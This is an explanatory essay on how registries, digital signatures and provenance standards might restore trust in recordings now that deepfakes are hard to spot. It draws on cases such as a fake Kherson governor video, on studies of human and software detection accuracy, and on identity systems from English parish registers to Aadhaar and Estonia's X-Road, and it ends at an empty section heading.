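# Trust in registries when recordings can be faked

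## Three ways to decide whether to believe a recording

Photographs, films and sound recordings have long served as evidence in courts, newsrooms and private life, because anyone could look or listen and form a judgement. Generative AI, software that makes pictures, voices and video on request, has made that judgement less reliable, because a convincing likeness of a real person now costs very little to produce. Many proposed remedies rely less on the recording and more on a registry, an authoritative list of people, organisations, devices or keys that others can consult. Governments already keep lists of births, passports and office-holders, and companies keep lists of the software publishers whose programs a computer will accept. People disagree about how much to rely on such lists and who should run them.

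On 8 September 2025 a pro-Russian Telegram channel posted a fake video of Oleksandr Prokudin, head of Ukraine's Kherson regional administration. He appeared to tell residents that the president had agreed to give up the right bank of the Dnipro and that troops were already withdrawing. He also talked of evacuating civilians, according to *Russians are spreading a fake video*, by the Ukrainian disinformation monitor Detector Media. Both the face and the voice were synthetic. The channel presented the clip as a leak from sympathisers inside the administration, recorded in advance for release once an order came from Kyiv. Detector Media warned that such a clip could make people flee in panic and help Russian troops advance. A resident who received it on a phone could check it in three ways.

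Inspection means judging from the recording itself, by eye, ear or detection software, whether it looks or sounds generated. In one fake video, reporters at Most, a Kherson news site, noticed that the lips did not match the words, the voice sounded unnatural and the picture consisted of a few looping fragments. A better generator would have left fewer of these faults. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Generative AI Paradox* that a familiar voice or a plausible document used to count as proof because faking one took effort, and that it now takes little. Detection software helps only partly, because compression, re-encoding and deliberate tampering all make its results worse.

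Inspection also misses real footage with a false caption. Floods and mudslides in Nepal killed at least 616 people on 26 August 2026, with debris reaching the valley at around 8:30 a.m. Borkotoky (2026) reports in *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* that a misattributed video of the disaster was online by lunchtime. When such footage is real, a detector that finds no trace of generation is correct, but the viewer is still deceived.

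Provenance is the record of where a recording came from and what was done to it. Tracing it can show who made or signed a file and whether the file has changed since. The trail of the Kherson clip ended at an anonymous channel, which a local news outlet had earlier linked to a suspected collaborator. That was suspicious but not proof of a fake, because genuine leaks also come through anonymous channels. Tracing is far more conclusive when the original turns up. Olenin's *Russian disinformation claims Ukraine preparing migrant benefits to 'replace' population* describes a clip of Ruslan Zaparaniuk, a former head of the Chernivtsi region, apparently announcing job benefits and leadership quotas for migrants. The footage came from a 17 November 2023 interview about help for Ukrainians displaced by the war. Somebody had replaced the sound, and a detection service put the probability of a synthetic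 voice at 99%.

The remaining check is to look up the speaker, or the key that signed the file, in a registry to see whether a record ties that person or key to the claimed name and office. This helped in the Chernivtsi case because the forgers had got Zaparaniuk's surname and post wrong, and by presidential decree Ruslan Osypenko had headed the administration since 8 January 2026. For the Kherson clip the same lookup would have been misleading, because Prokudin really did head the region. Looking up a name can expose a careless forger, but not one who knows who holds the office. To confirm a recording, the resident would need something in the file itself that only Prokudin's office could have put there.

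### Digital signatures

A digital signature can show whether a recording has been altered since it was signed. *Understanding Digital Signatures*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how. The signer has two matching keys, which are very long numbers. One is secret and the other is public. The signer's software reduces the file to a short string of characters called a hash, which changes completely if any part of the file changes. It then uses the secret key to turn the hash into a signature, which goes with the file. The recipient's software computes the hash again and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches it. If it does, nobody has altered the file since it was signed, and the signature came from someone with the secret key. A forger who changes one word of a speech cannot make a new matching signature without that key.

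A digital signature fits only the file it was made for, so a copy of it on another document fails the test, whereas anyone can copy a picture of an ink signature from one page to another. *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media* (Bureau of AI, 2026) describes a generated document that circulated in Mississippi in 2026 as an advisory from the governor. It announced restrictions on trail rides, bonfires and large outdoor gatherings, and carried state seals and a fabricated signature.

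However, the mathematical check does not show whose key it is. To find out, the receiver needs a certificate, a small file in which a certificate authority confirms, with its own digital signature, that a public key belongs to a particular person or organisation. The receiver's software also needs a trust list, a published list of the signers or certificate authorities whose signatures it accepts. A signature therefore combines provenance with the registry, since the match between signature and file shows that nothing has changed, and the record behind the certificate gives the signer's name.

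Some media is already signed using C2PA, an open industry standard that attaches a signed record of origin and edits to a photograph or video. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) caution that valid provenance does not prove that the content is true, because viewers can trust it only as far as they trust the signer. They also don't want people to dismiss authentic media that carries no provenance. If the Kherson administration had signed every video it published, the missing signature on the Telegram clip would have been a strong warning. A missing signature means much less when an office signs only some of its videos.

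Signing also requires the owner to guard the secret key, on which almost all of the security depends according to CISA, and the viewer's device to check the signature. *Russian TV and radio stations hacked with fake Putin message* (DW, 2023) describes how hackers took over stations near the Ukrainian border in June 2023 and broadcast a fake Vladimir Putin announcing martial law and a general evacuation. Viewers had good reason to trust the channel. Signing would have helped them only if their sets checked signatures and the key was stored where the hackers could not reach it.

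A signed recording can be trusted only if the mathematics behind the signature also holds up. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that there was no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier the US National Security Agency had told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to find and remove several methods, including some widely used to sign software. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency's guidance does not describe those methods as broken, and that a presidential order of June 2026 sets a 2031 deadline for moving the digital signatures of the most important systems to newer methods. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, remains confident in the replacements it has approved. Anyone who keeps signed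 recordings as long-term evidence may have to sign them again before the older methods fail.

### The life of a registry entry

The first registry most people enter is the civil registry. Civil registration is the continuous, permanent, compulsory and universal recording of births, deaths, marriages and similar events. The United Nations' *Principles and Recommendations for a Vital Statistics System* sets the international standard for it. Many countries have yet to make registration universal. According to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Civil registration and vital statistics*, countries register 98% of deaths in the organisation's European region and 10% in its African region.

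The United States also has a registry of the bodies that may send the public an evacuation warning, and its entries are easy to follow. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which carries official warnings to telephones, radio and television.

Enrolment is when somebody checks an applicant and adds it to the registry. Under FEMA's sign-up instructions, a county that wants to send warnings completes a course of about two hours, obtains compatible software and signs an agreement with the agency. It then applies for permission to alert the public, stating which kinds of alert it will send and over what area, and a designated state official reviews and signs the application. Tribal governments do not need the state's approval. All later checks depend on enrolment, because a certificate given to an impostor would pass every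 technical test.

Once the county completes the process, FEMA adds it to the record, a public list of alerting authorities. More than 1,600 of them use the system, according to FEMA's *Alerting Authorities*. The county also receives a credential, a card, file or key that shows what an issuer has recorded about its holder. Here it is a digital certificate that the county uses to sign its alerts. Lucero, a FEMA official, told broadcasters in *IPAWS expiration dates* (2014) that the certificate and the agreement each lasted three years.

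FEMA is the issuer here, the county is the holder, and each broadcaster is a verifier, the party that tests the credential. The FCC, the American communications regulator, explains the procedure in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Supplies Guidance* (2019). The broadcaster's device first confirms that the signature matches the contents of the alert and came from the certificate sent with the alert. The device then tests that certificate against a chain of others already in its memory, ending in a "root" certificate that it accepts without further proof. If any link fails, the device must reject the alert.

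Records and credentials go out of date and need updating. In 2019 one of the IPAWS certificates installed in every broadcaster's device was due to expire on 8 November, and the replacement came only on 28 October. A station that had not installed it in time would have rejected genuine alerts as invalid, so the FCC gave stations 60 days' grace. An outdated record can also help a forger. The Chernivtsi clip would have been harder to expose if the administration's website had still listed its former head.

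A registry can end an entry by revoking the credential or key, which makes checks on it fail. Revocation is most urgent when a secret key is stolen, because the thief's signatures otherwise pass the same checks as the owner's. FEMA also has a milder measure for authorities that fall out of practice. Each must send a test message every month, and one that misses three months in a row loses access to the live system until it completes a test.

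A message can pass inspection, provenance and registry checks and still be wrong. At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County, an enrolled authority, issued an evacuation warning for a wildfire called the Kenneth Fire. It went to nearly 10 million residents, most of them nowhere near the fire. Congressman Robert Garcia (2025) attributes the error to the county's software supplier, Genasys. The outline of the evacuation area never reached the channel for phone alerts, and the software did not warn staff that it was missing. Los Angeles County (2025) adds that nobody could reproduce the fault. Staff cancelled the alert within three minutes and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later. All three checks would have supported the original warning, which was a genuine message from the right office. The registry establishes who may issue a warning, but the decision to issue one is "a matter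 of local judgment", in FEMA's words, and judgement or software can go wrong.

People who want to know whether a region really is evacuating have to compare the claim with other evidence. Besides commenting on the lips and the voice, the reporters at Most argued that a voluntary withdrawal made no sense, because Russian forces had been trying to retake Kherson for a third year with heavy losses and its surrender would open a road to Mykolaiv and Odesa. For a video of floods in downtown San Francisco, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) combined evidence about the file, a detector score of 99.6% and the AI label on the TikTok original, with the absence of any report of flooding from established news outlets. Sometimes a call to the supposed speaker is enough. In July 2026 a generated video of the governor of Yogyakarta, in Indonesia, spread over WhatsApp as part of a scam, and the OECD's *AI-Generated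 Deepfake Video of Yogyakarta Governor Used in Scam* (2026) records that the local government confirmed it was fake.

### Three meanings of "centralized"

Much of the disagreement over registries comes from the word "centralized", which people use for three separate arrangements. One body may decide who is recorded, which lets it shut people out. One place may store the records, which can make it a single point of failure, meaning that its loss or corruption stops or corrupts everything that depends on it. One service may handle every check, so its operator learns who presented a credential, to whom and when. That operator can follow people from one transaction to the next, even if it never refuses anybody or loses a file.

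In the American alert system, FEMA, with the states, decides centrally who may send warnings. Each broadcaster's own device checks the warnings locally, without having to report to FEMA. Every device relied on the same chain of certificates, so local checking did not remove the shared weakness that appeared in 2019.

In the Netherlands, municipalities maintain the population register, so the work is spread across the country. A government could leave these records in its town halls and still route every query through one national service. The operators of that service would see every check but store none of the entries. The most decentralized option is the "web of trust", which CISA describes as an alternative to certificate authorities. Its users sign the certificates of people whose identities they can verify, and no central body makes decisions. A newcomer with few signatures is therefore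 hard for a stranger to verify.

### Five positions on what should replace inspection

The main answers to the decline of inspection differ partly in which of these arrangements they accept.

- Advocates of public registries want governments, which already record births and issue passports, to provide the proof of identity on which trust in recordings and online dealings can rest.
- Advocates of industry trust lists want cameras, editing programs and publishers to sign media, and want companies to maintain the lists of signers that checking tools accept.
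- Another camp would give people credentials that a verifier can check without consulting a central database, so that no single service has to hold the records or watch them in use.
- Defenders of ordinary testimony and corroboration hold that people believed recordings mainly because of who presented them and what other evidence agreed, and that this practice can continue without a new registry.
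- Opponents of central registries argue that the power to list, track and exclude people is a greater danger than the forgeries it would help to catch.

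## How well people and software still tell real recordings from generated ones

All five positions respond to a decline in how well people and software tell real recordings from generated ones. Researchers measure it by showing people or software a mixture of both and counting two kinds of mistake: fakes taken for real, and real recordings taken for fakes. Several recent experiments suggest that the second kind deserves as much attention as the first, which is the focus of most public worry.

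### Video

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested clips like the Kherson one, in which one person speaks to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. They collected 271 real clips and had a language model describe each one. Seven recent video generators, four commercial and three free to download, produced 2,420 imitations from the descriptions, some of them also starting from the first frame of the real clip. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged whether clips were real or fake in sessions of 30. Half the clips in each session were fake, but the volunteers did not know that.

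The volunteers correctly identified 52.6% of the DF26 fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. In the same sessions, they identified 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from two other collections, which were made mainly by swapping or animating faces. They did about equally well on the real clips from all three collections, so the new generators probably account for the lower score on the DF26 fakes.

The volunteers did somewhat better than Shykula and colleagues suggest in calling 52.6% barely above chance. They flagged 24.0% of real clips and flagged fakes about twice as often, whereas viewers who saw no difference would have flagged both at the same rate. Their detection rate depended heavily on the generator. They caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, a commercial system, and 47.5% of those from Google's Veo 3.1. When the free LTX 2.3 started from a real first frame, they caught only 25.2%,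 so they could not tell its clips from real footage.

The volunteers had much less information than a resident of Kherson would have had. Every clip lasted five seconds and had no sound, so they couldn't notice an odd voice or lips out of step with the words. They also saw no caption or source. The commercial generators contributed no podium speeches because of the platform's restrictions. But the volunteers knew they were looking for fakes, and people scrolling through a Telegram channel often aren't looking for them.

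In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 18 real and 18 generated clips, again without sound, to 87 people with no professional background in AI or video. The clips were of film scenes, historical scenes and landscapes. The viewers were right 60% of the time. They correctly identified 64% of the real clips and 43% of those generated from a written description alone. They judged real landscapes correctly only about 48% of the time.

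The fakes made from a still picture were the easiest to spot in that study, at 79%. They came from an earlier model in the LTX family. In DF26, clips from its 2026 successor, also made from a still, fooled about three in four viewers. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different subjects and clip lengths, and the earlier one had only six clips of each kind. Still, it suggests that learning the faults of older generators does little to help people spot newer fakes.

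Other studies have mostly had similar results. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. In 17 of them, the researchers had no confidence that people did better than chance. People did best with voices. Warning people may also help. In one study of 21 people chatting by text, those warned that their partner might be a machine judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who weren't warned.

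### Voices

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about whether recordings in English were real or generated. Each recording had an even chance of being real, and the fakes came from 138 voice systems. A 2021 version of the game had 472 players and 13 systems.

In 2021 players recognised 72.9% of the fakes and 72.7% of the real recordings. In 2026 they recognised 71.2% of the fakes but only 64.1% of the real recordings, so they mistook more than a third of the real ones for fakes. Müller and Choong conclude that listeners have grown more sceptical of all recordings, not worse at hearing the faults of synthetic speech.

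Greater suspicion is probably not the whole explanation. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have flagged more fakes as well as more real recordings, but they flagged slightly fewer fakes. They must also have become worse at telling the two apart, which fits the results for particular systems. Players caught 75.4% of the fakes from an older type of voice system and 61.3% of those from commercial services. The real recordings had changed too. At least one of the three collections that supplied them appeared after 2021, and a harder set of real voices could explain part of the fall. The players were also volunteers who had chosen a game about fakes.

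Practice helped a little. Players were right 67.0% of the time in their first five rounds and 71.0% after more than 15, and they stopped improving after about 20. The game showed players the correct answer after each round. Self-rated IT experts did about four percentage points better than the rest. Age and being a native English speaker made little difference.

### What a viewer's suspicion is worth

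About half the recordings in these experiments were fake. The share is probably much lower in most other settings, but nobody knows what it is. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), systematic data on how often AI-generated content causes harm, and how severe that harm is, are still limited. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 clips are fake, and that viewers do exactly as well as the DF26 volunteers.

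| | Viewers say "fake" | Viewers say "real" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake clips | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| Real clips | 228 | 722 | 950 |
| Total | 254 | 746 | 1,000 |

Viewers flag 254 of the 1,000 clips, of which 26 are fake, so about one flag in ten is right. Most flags fall on real clips because there are so many more of them. Of the 746 clips that viewers judge real, 24 (3.2%) are fake. The share among all the clips is 5%, so passing a careful look lowers the chance that a clip is fake by less than two percentage points.

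The general rule is short. Call the share of fakes s, the proportion of fakes that viewers flag h, and the proportion of real clips that they flag f. The chance that a flagged clip is fake is then

s × h ÷ (s × h + (1 − s) × f).

If 5% of clips are fake, and viewers flag 52.6% of the fakes and 24% of the real clips, about 10% of the flagged clips are fake. If half the clips are fake, as in the experiments, 69% of the flagged clips are fake. A viewer's suspicion therefore deserves much more weight when the clip comes from a channel with a record of posting fakes, and viewers cannot see that record in the picture. The 5% is only an illustration, and viewers who are not expecting fakes would probably flag fewer clips of both kinds.

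### Detection software

Shykula and colleagues also ran nine published detectors on DF26. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip, so 100% is perfect and 50% is guesswork. The nine scored between 75.6% and 94.3% on one of the older collections, but between 44.0% and 69.7% on DF26. The detector that had scored 94.3% fell to 49.8%.

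All nine detectors had been trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces, so the results partly reflect outdated training data. To check this, the researchers retrained the strongest detector on podium clips from one of the free generators. They then tested it on four commercial generators that were not in its training data, and it scored at least 93.1% on three of them but only 69.9% on the fourth, Kling 3.0. Retraining on clips from a second free generator left the average score almost unchanged, and clips from a third lowered it. Retraining can evidently improve a detector, but its owner cannot be sure beforehand which fakes to train it on.

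People and software also failed on different clips. Volunteers found Grok's videos the easiest to identify, but eight of the nine detectors scored below 50% on them, meaning those detectors tended to rate the fakes as less suspicious than real footage. The LTX clips that viewers could not tell from real footage were among the easier ones for software, and three detectors scored about 80% or more on them.

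Müller and Choong's detector did much better than people in the listening game, scoring 94.5%, compared with 95.5% in 2021. It scored lowest, about 84%, on two newer families of voice system. These results need some caution because the lead author also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices, and the detector is the researchers' own. The detector's training data may also have included fakes from some of the same voice systems, since it was trained on public and internal data and the test fakes came largely from public collections. Müller and Choong warn that detectors generalise poorly to voice systems they were not trained on.

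Buyers have little independent evidence of how well commercial detectors work. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on the same 100 still images, 79 fake and 21 real. It used deliberately hard images, including face swaps on ordinary selfies, stills from generated video and real photographs with one small area changed by a phone's editing tool. The table gives results for some of the detectors.

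| Detector | Type | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 77 of 78 | 3 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 66 of 79 | 2 of 21 |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | Commercial | 24 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
| Gemini | General-purpose AI model | 41 of 79 | 1 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General-purpose AI model | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 |
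| GLM-5.2 | General-purpose AI model | 71 of 79 | 21 of 21 |
| dima806 | Free download | 79 of 79 | 19 of 21 |

Neural Defend was well ahead of the other detectors, though it returned no verdict on one image. The free detector that came last was right on 81 images out of 100, but that figure is misleading because a program that answered "fake" every time would have been right on 79. TruthScan and Hive scored fakes above real images about nine times in ten, but at the standard cut-off they missed most of the fakes. A better cut-off would make both more useful.

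At Neural Defend's rates, a set of 1,000 pictures with 50 fakes would produce about 185 flags, 49 of them correct. Fewer than one fake would be missed on average. It would be an excellent filter, but nearly three in four of its flags would be wrong. These numbers are uncertain because the test included only 21 real images. One more mistake on those images would have added about 45 false alarms per 1,000 pictures. Even a detector that wrongly flagged none of the 21 could still wrongly flag more than 10% of real images in general.

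Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, tested twenty image detectors against ten generators released between December 2022 and May 2026. The best detector available when each generator came out scored 99.5% on the earliest generator and 76% on the newest, and most of the others were close to chance on the newest. A forger can also attack the software directly. When the researchers altered each image's pixels by amounts too small to see, chosen to mislead the detector, all twenty detectors fell below 2% accuracy.

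### Certifying that a picture is real

Hashmi and colleagues offer the best case so far that inspection can be made reliable again. Their method tries to recreate a picture, then either certifies the original as real or declines to answer.

The software runs a generator backwards to find the input that would have produced the picture. It then runs the generator forwards from that input and compares the result with the original, more by what the two show than by matching pixels. A close match means that the generator could have made the picture, so the software does not certify it and supplies the copy as evidence. It issues a certificate only if every generator in its collection fails to make a close copy. To set the limit for a close match, the researchers ran the procedure on pictures they knew were generated and chose a limit at which at most 1% would get a certificate.

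The limit held up against some determined attempts to beat it. The researchers altered generated pictures in 24 ways, including cropping, compressing and blurring them. Only heavy added noise lifted a picture slightly over the ordinary limit, and it stayed under a stricter limit set for attackers. In another trial, an attacker made 100 pictures, kept the most promising one and adjusted its pixels, but reached less than half the score needed. That trial used a single prompt, and the researchers say a stronger attack might succeed. Splicing two images together or photographing a screen might also work.

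A certificate covers only the generators in the collection, and the method needs a full copy of each, so it cannot test against private commercial models or privately modified versions of public ones. Hashmi and colleagues accept that a certificate therefore does not prove that a camera took the picture.

The larger problem is that few pictures qualify. Of 3,000 images collected from Reddit, 1,116 cleared the limit set for a 2022 generator, but only 55 to 79 cleared the limits set for four generator versions from 2024. That is at most 2.6%, which undermines the 1% guarantee. In the earlier example of 1,000 items with 50 fakes, an average of 0.5 fakes would get a certificate. If real pictures qualify at the same rate as the Reddit images, about 17 to 25 of the 950 real ones would get one too. Between 2% and 3% of the certified pictures would then be fake, hardly better than the 3.2% for clips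 that look real to a student. The true rate for real photographs could be higher, because the Reddit collection included AI art and nobody had checked which images were real. But each better generator can copy more of what cameras record, so the share of pictures that anyone can certify is likely to keep shrinking.

### The liar's dividend

Doubt about real recordings helps anyone whom a real recording would embarrass or convict. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, named this advantage the liar's dividend and argued that convincing fakes make it easier for liars to escape accountability for things that are true. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, adds that false denials become more persuasive as the public learns how realistic fakes have become. Campaigns to warn people about fakes may therefore also help liars.

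In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such denials work. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real political scandals, followed by a response the researchers had written for the politician. Some responses stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and others blamed opponents and urged supporters to rally. For text reports, claiming the story was fake won the politician more support than silence or an apology, and at least as much as a plain denial. For video, such claims mostly failed, although the appeal to supporters worked in one study. The claims did not generally lower trust in the media, and their effect on belief in the scandal was mixed. In another experiment, the researchers found that fact-checking could erase the politician's gain.

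The weak effect against video is the most reassuring of these findings, but it may already be out of date. The study appeared in February 2024, well before any of the generators in DF26, when people had better reason to think video was hard to fake. The experiments also measured reactions to a single response in a survey, so they could not show what happens when people hear the same excuse for years.

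Conditions were harder in Iran in January 2026, when nationwide protests coincided with severe restrictions on the internet. Chopra (2026), in *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction*, reports that the monitoring company NewsGuard found seven generated videos of the protests, with about 3.5 million views in total. Both supporters and opponents of the government had made them. DW found old footage circulating as new. The essay *How Doubt Became a Weapon in Iran* describes how the many real videos of demonstrators also faced accusations of AI manipulation, during a crackdown that appears to have killed thousands. People also doubted government footage. According to Iran International's *Iran state media rally video draws online doubts* (2026), social media users pointed out apparent inconsistencies in a state video of a rally in Tehran.

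These accounts show that both sides had fakes to point to and that accusations were common, but they don't measure how many people stopped believing a real video as a result. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) still regards the tactic as a standard feature of modern conflict. It adds that people were already dismissing Palestinian footage as staged before AI gave them a new way to do it, and even a perfect detector would not end such long-standing hostility.

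### Where inspection still helps

When someone watches a short clip on a phone, their impression that it looks real is now weak evidence, and it is no evidence with the generators that are hardest to detect. People do somewhat better at judging voices by ear, although commercial voices are the hardest to detect. A few people may have a talent for spotting fakes. Ramos's review includes a study of 250 people in which some were consistently better than others at picking out generated faces.

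A specific fault is better evidence of a fake than an impression, because other people can check it. The reporters at Most, for example, could point to looping fragments in the Kherson video. Such faults still expose careless fakes, but their absence is weaker evidence that a recording is real than it used to be, because forgers can repair them. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes image generators that let a user correct one part of a picture at a time, and others that keep the same faces across many pictures. Several images that agree with one another may therefore all come from one forger. Some generators also search the web, so a fake image of an event that never happened can include a real street sign.

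Software is most useful to people who can test it on current fakes and tolerate its errors. A platform can use a strong detector to choose clips for staff to examine, since a false alarm then wastes only their time. A newsroom that wants to vouch for a picture needs a method that rarely passes a fake, and the one method claimed to do this can clear very few pictures. None of these experiments tested forensic examiners who had the original camera file and days to study it, so they are not evidence that such examination fails, but few people who receive a clip on Telegram have that file or that much time.

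## The case for public identity registries, and the problem of false enrolment

When inspection cannot settle whether a clip of a governor is genuine, the best remaining evidence is who vouches for it. Advocates of public registries want governments to supply that evidence, because governments already record who people are. The state would be the root of trust, the authority whose records other checks accept without further proof. A government office would confirm that a key belongs to a person, the person would sign recordings with it, and a viewer's phone could check the signature. The forger in the Kherson case knew that Prokudin was the governor but would not have had his key.

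### Why a government should keep the list

Governments in rich countries already have records of nearly everyone. Death registration is nearly complete in Europe, and 94% of American adults have a driving licence or a passport, according to a US government figure reported by Government Executive (2025). Few companies could match that coverage, since nobody has to join a company's list. Coverage matters because a viewer may need to check anybody, from a governor to a passer-by who filmed a fire.

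A legislature also decides what a public registry may record, and courts can review its refusals. The US Privacy Act of 1974 lets citizens and permanent residents ask a federal agency to correct its records about them and sue if it refuses. An American company that drops a signer from its trust list usually has no comparable duty. The difference is smaller in Europe, where data protection law requires both companies and governments to correct personal data. Even a strong right to correction helps only people who discover the error and can prove it.

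Szreter (2013), a Cambridge historian writing with Keith Breckenridge in *A registration crisis?*, argues that individuals need the state's archives and legal system to authorise or verify their identity. Szreter and Breckenridge infer that the person and the state both have a claim on the resulting record, and they ask whether a person's right to control it could hold against the state as well as against a company.

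### Registration as a source of rights

In 1538 Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's chief minister, ordered every parish in England and Wales to record baptisms, marriages and burials. Szreter argues in *The right of registration* that these registers gave ordinary people rights they could enforce. He quotes Cromwell's reasons, which included avoiding disputes over age, descent, inheritance and legitimacy. An heir could use an entry to prove whose child she was. At most 20% of men and fewer than 10% of women could read in 1540. Szreter offers this as evidence that poor countries need not wait for mass literacy before registering everyone.

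Poor relief gave the registers another use. Statutes of 1598 and 1601 made each parish tax its own property owners to support its poor, so a parish had a motive to deny that a claimant belonged to it. From 1662 the Settlement Acts set out which parish owed relief to whom, according to birth, residence and work. When two parishes disagreed, a local magistrate could decide, and in some cases the registers alone were enough to settle the matter. Szreter thinks taxpayers accepted the system partly because such disputes could be resolved. Labourers could leave home for work knowing that some parish would have to support them in sickness or old age. Szreter connects this security to England's early economic growth and to its escape from famine deaths in the 17th century, long before the rest of Europe.

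The economic part of the argument is difficult to test because England also had cheap local courts and land that owners could sell freely. Scotland and Ireland had neither the Poor Law nor the Anglican registers, so comparing them with England cannot separate the effect of the records from the effect of poor relief. Szreter says only that the registers were "probably" crucial to taxpayers' consent. His legal point needs less support. A poor family could use an official entry as evidence against a parish that wanted to remove them, although the parish could also use the registers to refuse a stranger.

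Historians disagree about what Cromwell intended. Orme (2026), in *Book review*, a review of a new history of the registers, writes that Cromwell gave no reason for the order and probably acted out of fear of Anabaptists and Catholics. *The Paper Parish* contrasts Szreter's reading with G. R. Elton's, which was that Cromwell wanted statistics for the government. Orme and Szreter may both be right if the order gave no purpose and Cromwell explained it elsewhere. How the registers were later used matters more to the argument about rights than why Cromwell ordered them.

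Many parishes started their registers well after 1538, according to *The Earliest Parish Registers of the Diocese of Canterbury*, and Orme adds that poor supervision led to losses. In 1598 the Church ordered parishes to use parchment and send off copies of their entries. As more families left the Church of England, more births went unrecorded, and from 1812 the courts would not accept Nonconformists' own registers as evidence. Parliament responded with civil registration, which began in 1837 and ran alongside the church's registers. In some parts of England up to 15% of births were still missing from the civil registers until 1875, when the law put the duty to register on parents. Advocates of state registries can fairly cite this history, since the state's system was open to families the church's registers had missed.

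*Registration and Recognition* (Breckenridge and Szreter, 2012) extends the case to other countries. In the foreword, the historian C. A. Bayly sums up their view that registration underlies recognition, and so entitlement. Abolitionists used registers of enslaved people in the British Caribbean as evidence against the illegal slave trade. Indian states with more schooling, such as Kerala, also registered more births, though competent government could explain both. Bayly concludes that registration can serve oppression or equality, depending on the rulers. Szreter accepts the danger, citing the Nazis' use of Dutch records to find Jews, and proposes conditions that few existing systems meet. Each entry would be the private property of the person it describes, closed to companies and state agencies except for public health research, and the registry would be independent of elected governments.

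### Aadhaar: one database, one number per person

India's Aadhaar is the largest identity registry in the world. The Unique Identification Authority of India, a government body, has issued more than 1.3 billion of its 12-digit numbers since 2010.

A resident enrols at a centre, where an operator copies the person's name, date of birth, sex and address from documents. Someone without documents can rely on an approved introducer or the head of the family. The operator then takes a photograph, ten fingerprints and scans of both irises. The software encrypts everything and sends it to the authority's central database.

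The authority next checks for duplicates by comparing the new fingerprints and irises with those of everyone already enrolled, and it issues a number only if it finds no match. The size of the database makes this difficult. Even if only one comparison in a trillion wrongly found a match, about one new applicant in 770 would match a stranger among 1.3 billion records. A single fingerprint cannot come close to that accuracy, so the authority collects twelve biometric samples and has staff review doubtful cases.

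Authentication is an easier task, because the system compares the person with only one record. A customer opening a bank account gives their identity number along with a fingerprint, an iris scan, a face image or a code sent to a registered phone. The bank's request travels through a licensed intermediary to the central database, which returns a yes or a no. With the customer's consent, a fuller version of the service also returns their name, address and photograph. Some people have lost their food rations because authentication failed.

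Aadhaar is centralized in all three senses. One body decides who gets a number, one database stores the records, and one service handles the checks. The Aadhaar Act of 2016 forbids the authority from recording the purpose of a check, but the authority still learns which organisation requested it and when. The authority also issues a signed QR code, which a verifier can check without contacting the database.

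The search for duplicates ensures that each person has only one number, but it cannot show that the name attached to the number is correct. A person who has never enrolled and brings convincing false papers will pass, because their fingerprints match no existing record, and the false name will then have official backing.

Parishes usually recorded a child soon after birth, before witnesses, when few people had a reason to lie, whereas biometric registries often start with adults and whatever documents they hold. *Documentary government and mathematical identification* (Breckenridge, 2021) describes biometric systems as alternatives to the older paper registration, even as antidotes to it, and not as its next stage. The benefits that historians find in civil registration therefore do not automatically apply to a fingerprint database.

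### Estonia: separate databases and an exchange layer

Estonia leaves records with the bodies that collect them. The population register holds basic details and an 11-digit personal code for each resident, while health, vehicle and land records stay in separate databases. A system called X-Road has let the databases exchange data since 2001.

Suppose a benefits office needs an applicant's address. An official signs in and enters the applicant's personal code. The office's computer passes the query to a security server, a machine that the office runs at the edge of its own network. This server signs and encrypts the query and sends it over the internet directly to the population register's security server. The receiving server checks the signature and confirms that the benefits office has permission to make that query. The register returns the address by the same route, signed again, and both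 servers keep a time-stamped log.

A central server distributes the list of member organisations and approved certificate authorities, but addresses and medical files never pass through it. Each security server keeps a copy of the list, so members can still exchange data if the central server fails briefly. Estonian law also forbids agencies from building separate databases to collect the same data. For many of their records, residents can look up which bodies have consulted the data.

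Each resident also has a chip card, which they normally collect in person. The card holds one key for signing in and another for signing documents. An Estonian can use the second key to sign any file, including a video, and EU law gives that signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Estonia's system therefore comes closest, of those described here, to a public root of trust for recordings. However, the signature travels in a container file with the video, so it is lost if somebody extracts the clip and posts it on Telegram.

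Splitting the databases protects against the theft of everything at once, but it offers little protection against a false entry, because the other databases rely on the population register for the facts it holds. The personal code is the same everywhere, so if an impostor entered the register, the same false identity would be accepted across the government. The cards are also a shared weakness, as became clear in 2017 when hundreds of thousands of them were found to have flawed chips.

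### The American move towards cryptographic identity

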